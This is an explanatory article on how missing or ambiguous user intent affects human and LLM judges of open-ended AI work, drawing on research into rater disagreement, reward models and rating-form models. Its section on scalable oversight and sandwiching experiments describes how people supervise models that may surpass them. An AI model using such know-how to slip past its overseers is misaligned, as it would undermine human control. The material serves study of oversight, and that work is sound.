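# Underspecified instructions and unstated intent in judging open-ended AI work

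## Why does judging open-ended AI work depend on what the user meant?

An open-ended task, such as writing a report, researching a question or building a piece of software, has no fixed list of answers. When a language model does this kind of work, a judge (a person or another model) rates the result. But a person who asks for a report seldom writes down everything that would make it the right one. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out information that determines whether the result is correct, and the judge then has to guess what is missing.

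Suppose a product manager at a software company gives an AI a set of transcripts and types "Summarise these 40 customer interviews for Thursday's meeting". If the directors are meeting on Thursday to decide whether to drop a feature, she needs a one-page memo with a recommendation and the evidence for it. If the research team is meeting to plan its next round of interviews, she needs a thematic report that includes quotations and the opinions that only two or three customers held. If she is giving a talk, she wants a list of short lines to paste onto slides.

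Suppose the AI system returns an accurate twelve-page thematic report. The research team can work from it, but the directors can't. They have an hour and want to know whether to keep the feature, and the relevant passage is around page nine. The report is the wrong document for their meeting even though it contains no errors. The one-page memo would fail the research team just as badly, because it leaves out most of what the customers said.

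Computer scientists encountered this problem well before language models could write a usable summary. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, called the general-purpose summary an "ignis fatuus", a light that misleads travellers, because no single summary could suit every context in which people use summaries. She thought the most important factors were those of purpose: the situation in which people will use the summary, its audience, and its use. A reader may want a summary to replace the source, to preview it, or to recall it after reading. The manager's request identifies the situation only by its weekday and doesn't specify the audience or the use.

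Her example was a service that sends public librarians summaries of book reviews to help them choose what to buy. An evaluator could check whether the librarians reach any decision from the summary or, more strictly, whether they reach the decision they would have reached from the full review. The stricter test would suit the interviews if the directors are meeting to decide about the feature, because an evaluator could compare their decision with that of people who had read all 40 transcripts. If the report is meant to help plan further research, the test doesn't apply, because nobody is deciding about the feature. So the choice of test depends on how the evaluator reads the request.

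*What Makes a Good and Useful Summary* (2020) builds on these factors and proposes stating the summary's intended use in the judge's question. The evaluator asks which of two summaries is more useful for, say, replacing a chapter that a student has to learn for an exam, rather than which is better. This works when the evaluator knows the intended use, but in the case of the interviews, only the manager knows it.

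### Missing information, ambiguity and vagueness

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, studied tests of large language models (LLMs) in which a rater must pick one answer from a list. They use the term "task indeterminacy" for cases where some items in a test have more than one correct response. They attribute it to instructions that are ambiguous, giving too little information to identify a single interpretation, or vague, leaving it unclear where to draw the line. Their example asks raters whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may know the word as a fond name for fans of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and correctly answer no, while a Dutch rater who knows it as a slur from the Second World War could correctly answer yes.

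To score such items, Guerdan and colleagues define a valid response set, V, which contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. A model's true performance is the probability that its answer A is in this set, P(A ∈ V). Conventional scoring uses P(A = R), the probability that the answer equals R, a single label derived from the raters' answers. In a simulation with artificial data, the conventional score was lower than the true one, and the gap widened as the share of indeterminate items grew. The framework covers only tasks with a fixed list of options. Nobody could write out the valid response set for the 40 interviews, because it would have to contain every acceptable memo, report and slide list. Scores can still be too low there, since a judge with one reading in mind will reject work that is right under another.

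Vagueness is easiest to see in single words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) contrasts "harmful", which is ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, with "tall", which is vague because it has one meaning but no particular height at which it starts to apply. A word can be both ambiguous and vague. Even after a judge decides that "harmful" means emotional harm, many cases remain borderline. If the manager had asked for "a good summary of the main complaints", both "good" and "main" would have been vague. A judge who knew she wanted a memo would still not know whether a complaint made by five of 40 customers counts as a main one.

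A request can also leave out information the work depends on. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared missing information with ambiguity by testing AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. They wrote out the goal, context and constraints of 48 computer tasks in full, then made versions in which one of these was either ambiguous or absent. One task asks for a precise count of the lines in a file. Its ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, while the version with missing information names the file without specifying what to produce. Over 20,160 runs, missing information lowered the success rate more than ambiguity did, whether it affected the goal, context or constraints. Unclear goals lowered success partly because some agents stopped to ask questions and the experiment gave them no reply.

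The results for constraints matter most for judging. When a constraint was ambiguous or absent, agents' task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but their compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73 points. Many of these violations happened while the agents were working, such as when they opened a source the user had meant to keep closed, so a judge who saw only the finished files could easily have approved the work. Similarly, the manager might have forgotten to mention that two customers agreed to speak only if they weren't quoted by name. A judge who didn't know this would pass a report that named them.

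The categories overlap. Guerdan and colleagues define ambiguity as too little information for a single interpretation, which also describes much of what Huang and colleagues count as missing. In the manager's request, "summarise" has several readings because the purpose of the meeting is missing. It helps to call a request ambiguous only when it supports two or more distinct reasonable readings, whatever the cause, and to consider what would resolve each kind of problem. An ambiguity is resolved by choosing between the readings. Missing information has to come from someone who has it, and a vague word needs someone to decide exactly what it covers, because the language does not settle that.

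### Who holds the intent, and who judges

Intent is what the person making the request wants from the result, stated or not. The workshop abstract of *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes an ambiguous instruction as one with too little context to infer the speaker's intent. For the interviews, the speaker is the product manager, who may also be the overseer, the person who directs the AI system and decides whether to accept its work. But many of the ratings that developers use to train and test AI systems come from people who have never met the speaker.

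*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs, mostly for prompts that customers had submitted. About 57 per cent of the prompts called for open-ended generation or brainstorming. The contractors were told to infer the customer's intent as best they could, and to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors were not the users and could interpret a prompt differently from what the user intended. They also stopped asking contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", because the answer required too much speculation about how someone would use it.

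The contractors who produced the training data agreed about 73 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often they were right about what the customer meant. Two contractors who both assume the manager is preparing for a board meeting will agree that the memo is better than the thematic report, even if she was preparing a research session. And because contractors skipped the least clear prompts, the figure probably overstates how much they would agree on requests like hers.

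The judge may also be a language model, called an LLM judge. Researchers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its ratings with labels aggregated from several human raters (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*). If the raters misread the request in the same way, the LLM judge is checked against labels that reflect their mistake.

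Sometimes even users only partly know what they want. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) models a user whose requirements are fixed but only partly understood. When the software charges a customer twice for one order, the user notices, revises their understanding of what they need, and writes the next instruction accordingly. Similarly, the manager may not realize she wanted a recommendation until she opens a report without one.

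### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Much of the research on judging AI work starts from a different problem, the judge's lack of skill. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) want supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach roughly human performance. This was hard to study experimentally because no system yet broadly outperformed people.

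In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this problem for what she calls fuzzy tasks, where no simple algorithm can supply an adequate training signal. Giving health advice is a fuzzy task because it has nothing comparable to the wins and losses that supply a signal in the board game Go. She suggested choosing a fuzzy task and a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people, then looking for methods that let the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. This is called sandwiching because the model sits between the two groups. For example, people who cannot code might supervise a coding model, or people who speak only English might supervise a model that translates between English and French.

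Bowman and colleagues define three roles in their experiment. The model has most of the ability the task requires but does not reliably apply it. The non-expert participants have to get good work out of the model without expert help. The expert evaluators, who have the skills to oversee the task, come in only at the end to assess how well the others did. By definition, the non-experts understand the task and lack only some skill or knowledge needed to do it or check it, so the design assumes that everyone in the experiment agrees on what the task is.

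Bowman and colleagues ran their own experiment at Anthropic with the data-labelling company Surge AI, using multiple-choice questions from two existing sets. MMLU contains exam questions, many on specialised subjects. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. Participants could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, which often made mistakes, before choosing an answer. Each set had five participants and 100 questions per condition. The researchers excluded one participant from each set because those two did so well unaided that the model could no longer help them.

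| Condition | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with an unreliable assistant beat the assistant's best score by about ten points, and their own unaided score by far more. This showed that researchers could run sandwiching experiments with the models they had in 2022, but it is weak evidence for anything stronger. The groups were tiny, and participants learned the correct answer after every question, which no overseer of a real task can expect. Even among the groups' most confident answers, chosen by vote, 19 per cent were wrong on MMLU and 12 per cent on QuALITY. *Confirmation bias*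 (2025) discusses the result alongside other work in which the benefits of human-AI teams depended heavily on the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing proposals for scalable oversight work at all on fuzzy research tasks.

### Where the answer key comes from

Bowman and colleagues listed their reliance on "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" as one limitation of their experiment. Because every question had a correct option, they could score the answers against existing labels without using experts. Participants found the assistant useful for facts in a story but less so for questions of interpretation, such as the story's message, where it seemed more inclined to invent things. Those questions also had a correct option, so the participants' notes give only a hint of what happens in more open-ended work.

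The 40 interviews have no answer key, and there can't be one until someone has settled which document the manager wants, and perhaps also how many customers make a main complaint. Bringing the experts back does not settle these questions. A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* compared the non-expert to a business owner who has a rough idea of what a contract should achieve, and the model to a lawyer who knows contract law. The right expert for the sandwich would be an owner who is also a lawyer. By the same argument, an experienced analyst of interviews could write an excellent memo or an excellent thematic report and still know no better than a novice which one the manager needs for Thursday. The non-expert then contributes something the expert lacks, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) builds this arrangement into a sandwiching experiment.

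A judge can therefore reach a bad verdict on open-ended work by misreading the intent or by misjudging the work. Suppose that a colleague of the manager rejects the twelve-page report. He may have thought it was for a directors' meeting, when she was preparing for the research session. Or he may have had the right meeting in mind but skimmed the report and complained that it ignores pricing, when it has a section on pricing. Only the second mistake is judge error in the strict sense, which is a rating that the judge would withdraw after careful review without changing his reading of the task. Rereading the report will correct that mistake, but if he has the wrong meeting in mind, he can read all twelve pages carefully and still reject them until the manager tells him what Thursday's meeting is for.

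A rejection looks the same on the rating form in either case. For this reason, Guerdan and colleagues, in their 2025 work on LLM judges, model human ratings as a mixture, in which lapses of attention, and then the rating format, can affect how genuine differences of interpretation appear in the recorded score.

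## How much disagreement between judges comes from the task rather than from mistakes?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined why people disagreed when rating the same chatbot responses in two large collections. They concluded that most of the disagreements came from individual judges' preferences, and that underspecified prompts played a part in about a fifth of them.

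Each example in both collections has a prompt, usually from a real user, and two candidate responses. MultiPref has 10,000 examples. For each one, four judges compared the responses and marked their preference as significant or slight, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 examples, and three to five judges scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

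A preference is counted here as diverging if judges disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where every judge called a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, about 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some judges significantly preferred one response and some the other.

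### What the causes include

To find the causes of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and drew up ten categories. Three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each collection to check whether they applied the categories the same way. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

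| Cause | MultiPref, % of diverging pairs | HelpSteer2, % of diverging pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Task underspecification | 20 | 22 |
| Errors in the responses | 14 | 24 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20 | 0 |
| Refusals over safety | 16 | 0 |
| Technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Complying against refusing | 5 | 4 |
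| Refusals over the model's capabilities | 4 | 4 |

The columns add up to about 160 per cent because one pair can have several causes. If the longer of two responses also contains a false claim, the pair may count under both verbosity and errors. Adding the shares for verbosity and underspecification may therefore count some pairs twice. The shares are also imprecise. Zhang and colleagues don't state which sample the shares come from, but a share of 20 per cent would have a margin of error of roughly 11 points with 50 pairs, or 8 points with 100.

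A pair counts as task underspecification when the two responses address different valid readings of the prompt. For example, one user asked for an imitation of a database program by typing "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response introduced itself as a server and described its strengths, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. If the sampled pairs are typical, such disagreements affect about 8 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref and 5 per cent in HelpSteer2.

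Unstated intent probably affects more pairs than that. An underspecified prompt doesn't count here if both responses follow the same reading, and some of the splits over style may also come from missing information. When one user asked what "Schrodinger's cat" meant after overhearing the term, the judges split over how technical the explanation should be, which depends on how much physics the user knows. A judge who prefers the one-page memo on the 40 interviews may be thinking of the directors' meeting, but a researcher reading the ratings afterwards could attribute the choice to verbosity. The same category also includes judges who simply like short answers and wouldn't change their minds if they knew the purpose of the meeting.

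The "errors" category covers faults in the responses, such as invented facts or garbled text, that some judges missed or considered less serious than others did. It therefore combines judge errors, such as overlooking an invented fact that would have changed the rating, with differences of opinion about how serious a fault is, and shouldn't be read as the share of splits caused by careless judges. None of the ten categories covers misreading the prompt or clicking the wrong button, so the finding that the splits have sensible causes partly reflects which causes were on the list.

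### How reward models and LLM judges treat the splits

Developers use preference pairs to train reward models, which assign a score to a response and then guide the training of a language model. They usually take the majority preference as the correct label. In the common Bradley-Terry method, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

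P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when judges split over which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each collection. For one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, the two responses' scores differed by 1.57 points when the judges had agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had split sharply, and 0.86 when most had called a tie. The model therefore scored sharp splits more like clear wins than like ties, and a language model trained on such scores would learn to satisfy one side of the split.

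They then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, so that a wide range signals likely disagreement. They tested how often each method could tell a pair of responses on which judges sharply disagreed from a pair on which they agreed, where guessing would be right half the time. Ordinary reward models were right 40 to 49 per cent of the time and the best new ones 58 to 65 per cent, mostly without getting worse at predicting which response people preferred. The gain is modest, and the method identifies pairs that judges may disagree on but not why they disagree.

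With a widely used judging prompt, an LLM judge named a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs on which people diverged (73.8 per cent) as in those on which they agreed (73.1 per cent).

Zhang and colleagues also had an LLM judge score responses to underspecified prompts. Responses that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for those that answered several readings of the prompt at once. They then examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses LLM judges to score responses to real requests. In six underspecified cases, one model had asked for clarification, and its response lost in five of them.

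Six cases are very few, and the comparison of average scores included no human ratings. Users might also give a low mark to a clarifying question when they expected an answer. The penalty for asking also depends on the judge's instructions. The judging prompt in *TIPS* (2026) counts a request for clarification as acceptable and a direct answer as unacceptable, so a model that answers "What's the capital" with "Paris" fails. In *CLAIM* (2026), a GPT-5 judge and human judges both preferred a system built to ask clarifying questions over most alternatives, though ties were more common against the stronger models.

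### Dividing errors between the task and the model

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate how much error is inherent in a task. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 label material from four education datasets. The labels in one dataset measure how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student has just said, and those in another measure how grammatical a language learner's sentence is. Xu and colleagues treated the labels that earlier researchers had settled on as correct. Two graduate students in education then labelled 40 items per task, following the same instructions as the models.

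The method assumes that when people and a model make the same type of error, the task is partly responsible. If H is the proportion of items that people get wrong and M the proportion that the model gets wrong, then:

error due to the task = M × H / (H + M)

Xu and colleagues attributed the rest of M to the model. They calculated this separately for labels one step away from the correct one on the scale and for labels further away. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the part due to the task changed by less than 1 per cent in every dataset, while the part due to the model fell. Changing the prompts had a similar effect. They concluded that better models and prompts do little to reduce errors caused by the task.

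Much of that stability comes from the formula. Suppose people get 10 per cent of items wrong and a model gets 50 per cent wrong. The formula attributes 8.3 points to the task and 41.7 to the model. If a better model gets only 30 per cent wrong, those figures become 7.5 and 22.5, so the task's part barely changes, whatever the reason for the improvement. The formula uses only overall error rates, so the result would be the same if the people and the model had made errors on completely different items. It also attributes any slips by the two students to the task, although Xu and colleagues tried to reduce these by keeping sessions short and setting no time limit.

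There is better evidence that some tasks are harder for everyone to label consistently. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 published studies. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, people's average alpha with one another was 0.61, and the alpha between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for all but the oldest model. In the other seven, the average among people was 0.28, and the models' agreement with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Ambiguous items would produce this pattern, but so would difficult items with one right answer.

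### Checking the causes with the judges

Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts, responses and ratings, without knowing what the judges had been thinking. Their agreement shows that three researchers could apply the same categories fairly consistently, but not that a judge who chose the shorter response did so because it was shorter. Such labels are most convincing for underspecification, because anyone can see from the text that two responses follow different readings of the prompt. Even then, the labels establish only that judges could reasonably have disagreed over the reading, and they may have disagreed over something else.

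Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, compared the causes linguists had assigned to disagreements with people's own reasons for their labels. People read a passage and decided whether a statement about it was true, false or could be either. The linguists had assigned causes for 110 of the 122 items. Jiang and colleagues collected new labels with written explanations and sorted the explanations into the linguists' categories. The two sets of causes agreed poorly (alpha = 0.30). The explanations also showed that people took different parts of a statement to be its main point, a cause of disagreement the linguists had missed. The comparison is imperfect, because the explanations came from new people and only one researcher sorted them, but it is a reason to be cautious about causes that nobody has checked with the judges.

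*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had people review their own labels on the same true-or-false task. Four people labeled 500 items and explained each label. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error if the people who gave it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it. Of the 500 items, 188 contained at least one error. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the disagreement remained.

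This comes close to measuring judge error in the strict sense, although some people may have changed their reading of an item after seeing the other explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also chose items on which earlier labels had varied, so the error rate may not apply elsewhere. But the result shows that a disagreement can have a sensible explanation and still involve a mistake, which Zhang and colleagues' categories can't record.

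Judges of chat responses change their minds too, even when they wrote the request themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, then repeat the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68 per cent), and in 74 per cent of cases where their original preference was strong. A judge who picks her usual favourite 80 per cent of the time will match her earlier choice 68 per cent of the time. Four such judges with the same favourite would still split on about 59 per cent of pairs, more than the 39 per cent in MultiPref. The comparison is rough because the study had only ten people and MultiPref's figure leaves out pairs with only slight preferences. But it means that the amount of disagreement alone can't show that judges read the tasks differently.

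Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues labelled only the pairs on which judges diverged. If a fifth of the other pairs also had underspecified prompts, underspecification would not be making disagreement more likely. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) compares disagreement rates for prompts with and without such problems. HealthBench is a medical benchmark in which physicians decide whether a response meets a given criterion, and a separate process had already tagged many of its prompts by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, 13.2 per cent of cases with no uncertainty, and 13.4 per cent of cases where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself.

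If the cases with missing or ambiguous information had split at the lower rate of 13.2 per cent, there would have been about 31 per cent fewer disagreements across the 8,526 tagged cases. Borgohain and Mariathas emphasise instead that the tags explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. The two figures are compatible because physicians still agreed in 72 per cent of the cases with missing or ambiguous information, so the tag doesn't predict well which cases will split, even though a large share of the splits occur in cases that have it. The 31 per cent estimates the effect of the missing information only if the prompts with that tag are otherwise like the rest, and testing the effect would require giving judges the missing information. No physician rated the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from inconsistency.

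A judge who rates inconsistently may not have made a mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people sometimes give a rating without having any real preference, because the form requires an answer. Asking them again can reveal this, but not a difference in how they understand the question. If one judge takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can repeat their own ratings a month later, and a researcher who sees only those ratings may conclude that the two have different tastes.

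## Can ratings alone show whether a task is ambiguous or a judge is wrong?

Suppose 100 colleagues of the product manager read the AI system's report on the 40 interviews and answer Yes or No to the question "Is this a good summary?" Sixty say Yes and 40 say No. Those who said No may think the meeting calls for a different document. They may have found both answers defensible and picked one. Or they may have missed part of the report. The manager should respond differently in each case, but can't tell from the percentages which one applies.

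In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) model how such percentages arise. The paper is the published version of their work on checking LLM judges against human ratings. The first version included judge error in its main model, but by August 2025 they had moved the full model to an appendix and assumed in the main text that judges make no errors. The full model is the useful one here because it has separate terms for a judge's mistakes and for the effects of the rating form.

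### From a judge's opinion to a recorded rating

The model describes each rating in three steps. It starts with the judge's stable response set, which contains every option the judge would consistently endorse when working carefully. On a Yes/No form, the set can be only Yes, only No, or both. If a colleague thinks the report would suit a research session but not a directors' meeting, and doesn't know which one is planned, her stable set contains both Yes and No.

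The observed response set contains the options the judge would tick if the form asked for every reasonable one. It differs from the stable set when the judge overlooks a reasonable option or ticks an unreasonable one. For example, a colleague who skims past the section on pricing may tick only No, although he would have ticked only Yes if he had read it carefully.

The last step is the forced choice, where the form accepts exactly one option. If a judge's observed set has one option, the judge picks it. A judge who would have ticked both has to choose one, perhaps by guessing or by picking whichever seems safer.

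To describe a whole group of judges, the model uses four quantities:

- θ* (theta star) lists the share of judges who hold each stable response set.
- E, the error matrix, gives the probability of each observed response set for every stable one.
- F, the selection matrix, gives the probability of each single choice for every observed response set.
- O lists the share of judges who choose each option on the form.

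They combine as follows:

O = F(E θ*)

The calculation runs from right to left. It takes what the judges would endorse on careful reflection, applies their errors, and then applies the forced choice. A researcher who collects ordinary Yes/No ratings sees only O, but Guerdan and colleagues want to know θ*, because it includes the judges' genuine differences without their errors or the effects of the rating form.

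### Three ways to reach 60 per cent

Suppose that judges who find both answers reasonable choose between them at random. The share of Yes answers is then:

share choosing Yes = share ticking only Yes + ½ × share ticking both

At least three quite different groups of colleagues would produce 60 per cent. Each list below gives the shares for only Yes, only No and both, in that order.

In a firm split, 60 per cent of the judges accept only Yes as an answer and 40 per cent accept only No, so θ* = (0.6, 0.4, 0). No judge makes a mistake or has to guess, so 60 per cent of the recorded ratings are Yes.

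In a group where 20 per cent of people find only Yes reasonable and 80 per cent find both answers reasonable, θ* = (0.2, 0, 0.8). Half of the 80 per cent happen to choose Yes, so the total share choosing Yes is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

Suppose everyone in a group would say Yes on reflection, so θ* = (1, 0, 0), but 40 per cent of them miss something and answer No. The error matrix turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.6, 0.4, 0), and the form again records 60 per cent Yes.

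If judges disagree because of slips, the manager can give them more time, point them to the passages they missed, or go with the majority. With 25 judges who each slip 40 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time. None of this helps with a firm split. The manager needs to find out why the judges differ, and extra judges would only give her a more exact count of each side. When most judges find both answers reasonable, they have no error to correct. Training them to agree would teach them a convention for breaking ties, which would raise the agreement rate without improving anyone's understanding of the request.

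These three groups are extreme cases, and many mixtures of them are possible. Even if nobody makes mistakes and everyone who finds both answers reasonable picks one at random, a result of 60 per cent could come from a group in which anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent find both reasonable. If those people may also lean towards Yes, the share could be as high as 100 per cent.

Guerdan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even when judges make no errors, researchers can work out θ* from forced choices only if the rating task is fully specified, meaning the form has a separate option for every response set a judge might hold. A Yes/No form has two options for three possible sets, so it isn't fully specified. Adding a "Maybe" option fixes this, provided the instructions tell judges to choose it whenever they find both Yes and No reasonable. If some judges also use "Maybe" to mean the report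 is mediocre or they didn't have time to finish, the option no longer corresponds to one response set.

"Fully specified" here describes the rating form, and the manager's request can still be just as incomplete. The "Maybe" option would show how many colleagues find both answers reasonable, but not which document she needs. It also doesn't deal with mistakes, since the proof assumes there are none.

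### Which extra ratings separate the three

Response-set elicitation asks judges to select every option that could reasonably apply. It identifies the group in which most people find both answers reasonable, because 80 per cent of them would tick both boxes. It can't distinguish firm disagreement from mistakes, because a colleague who missed the pricing section and one who firmly believes the report is wrong for the meeting would both tick only No.

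To make that distinction, the same judges must rate the work again after enough time to have forgotten their first answers. Judges who are firmly split will answer as they did before. Judges who slipped the first time will often change their answers, unless they make the same slip again. The table shows what each group would do if every slip were independent of the last.

| What the judges do | Firm split, % | Both reasonable, % | Slips, % |
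|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Yes when they must pick one | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Tick only Yes | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Tick only No | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Tick both | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Change their single choice the second time | 0 | 40 | 48 |
| Change which boxes they tick the second time | 0 | 0 | 48 |

Repeating a forced choice doesn't by itself show whether the task is ambiguous or the judge is wrong. Judges who guess between two reasonable answers change their minds nearly as often as judges who make mistakes, and a study would need roughly 300 judges to reliably distinguish a 40 per cent rate of change from a 48 per cent rate. Existing studies of consistency are therefore hard to interpret. The people who changed their preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* may have made mistakes, or they may have found both answers acceptable and had to pick one.

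Collecting response sets twice would separate all three groups in the table, but it would work less well with real judges, because they tend to repeat their mistakes. A colleague who always skims long reports may miss the pricing section both times, answer No twice, and look like part of a firm split. To catch the mistake, someone has to show him the section and ask whether he stands by his answer. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did something similar when they had people review the explanations for their own labels.

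Response sets also depend on what judges notice. A judge who assumes that Thursday's meeting is for the directors, without considering another possibility, will tick only No. If half the judges assume this and the other half assume it is a research session, they will split evenly and nobody will tick both, even though the request is ambiguous. The share of judges who tick both therefore probably understates how many requests support two readings.

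Asking for response sets may take little extra effort on a simple form, and Guerdan and colleagues suggest it could even save effort, because judges no longer have to struggle to choose a single answer. The number of possible sets grows quickly on longer scales. A scale from 1 to 5 has 31, too many to estimate from a few ratings per item, so for one dataset with this scale Guerdan and colleagues reduced the scores to two options, counting 4 and 5 as positive. The method doesn't extend to scores on a continuous scale or to written feedback.

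### When judges slip or choose differently

The model makes two assumptions about the judges. First, judges with the same stable response set for an item are equally likely to make any given error. Second, the forced choice depends only on the item and the observed response set. Two judges who tick both boxes for the same item are therefore equally likely to choose Yes, even if they would have ticked different boxes on reflection.

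Both assumptions are doubtful for the interview report. An experienced analyst will probably miss less in twelve pages than a new colleague will. Among people who find both answers reasonable, a researcher may lean towards Yes because she likes detail, while someone who often prepares papers for the directors may lean towards No.

For one fixed group of judges this matters less than it may seem, because the equation still works if E and F describe the group's averages. The trouble starts when a researcher measures E or F in one group and applies it to another. Suppose a researcher has experts rate the report twice and finds that they slip 5 per cent of the time. She then collects ratings from novices, 60 per cent of whom say Yes. In fact all the novices would say Yes on reflection, but they slip 40 per cent of the time. If she assumes the experts' error rate, in both directions, and that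 nobody finds both answers reasonable, she solves:

0.6 = 0.95 × y + 0.05 × (1 − y)

Here y, the share of novices who firmly hold Yes, comes to about 0.61. She would conclude that 39 per cent of them firmly reject the report, although none do. She might then rewrite the instructions when the novices only needed more time to read.

Reviewing only the most careful judges' work, or using a few paid experts to check a large pool of crowd workers, would cause the same problem. Measuring error separately for each group avoids it but requires repeated ratings from each group. In the limitations section of the August 2025 edition, Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real judges may be less uniform than the model assumes.

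### Choosing an LLM judge by its agreement with people

The rating form also affects which LLM judge a developer chooses. If people and models break ties differently, the model that agrees best with people on forced choices may not be the one whose judgments are most like theirs. An appendix to the August 2025 edition gives an example in which two invented LLM judges, Z and W, rate a single item. The options are labelled Yes and No here.

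| | Only Yes, % | Only No, % | Both, % | Choice when both are reasonable | Forced choice of Yes, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 50 | 10 | No | 40 |
| LLM judge Z | 0 | 60 | 40 | Yes | 40 |
| LLM judge W | 40 | 50 | 10 | Yes | 50 |

On forced choices, Z matches people perfectly and W is off by ten points. But W's response sets are identical to people's, while Z's always include No. A developer who saw only the last column would pick Z.

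To see how much this matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial models on 11 existing rating tasks. They report results for eight models in the August 2025 version, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and for nine in the published version. Each model rated every item ten times with a prompt asking for the one best option and ten times with a prompt asking for all reasonable options.

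They then considered two uses for an LLM judge. In content filtering, it selects which outputs to hold back. In prevalence estimation, it estimates the share of a system's outputs that have some property, such as toxicity. Both uses need a yes-or-no decision about each item. An item counts as having the property if the share of raters whose response set includes the relevant option reaches a threshold, τ.

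Two groups of judges can make the same forced choices but give response sets that lead to different decisions. Suppose a company holds back any report that at least half of its judges think could reasonably be called "not good". In the firm split, 40 per cent would tick No, so the company releases the report. In the group where most find both answers reasonable, 80 per cent would tick No, so the company holds it back.

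For filtering, the experiments measured decision consistency, the share of items on which the LLM judge's ratings and people's ratings lead to the same decision. For prevalence, they measured estimation bias, the difference between the LLM judge's ratings and people's ratings in the share of items that count as positive. If 30 per cent of outputs count as toxic by people's response sets and 50 per cent by the LLM judge's, the bias is 20 percentage points.

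The main result of the published version is that an LLM judge chosen by forced-choice agreement can perform up to 31 per cent worse on these two uses than the one chosen by response sets. That is the largest gap found, so a typical gap would be smaller. On one task in the August 2025 edition, judging whether a statement follows from a caption-like sentence, a forced-choice measure and the bias measure picked the same model. The largest gap described there in detail comes from rating the fluency of news summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest bias, but one forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more.

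### How far the experiments support the result

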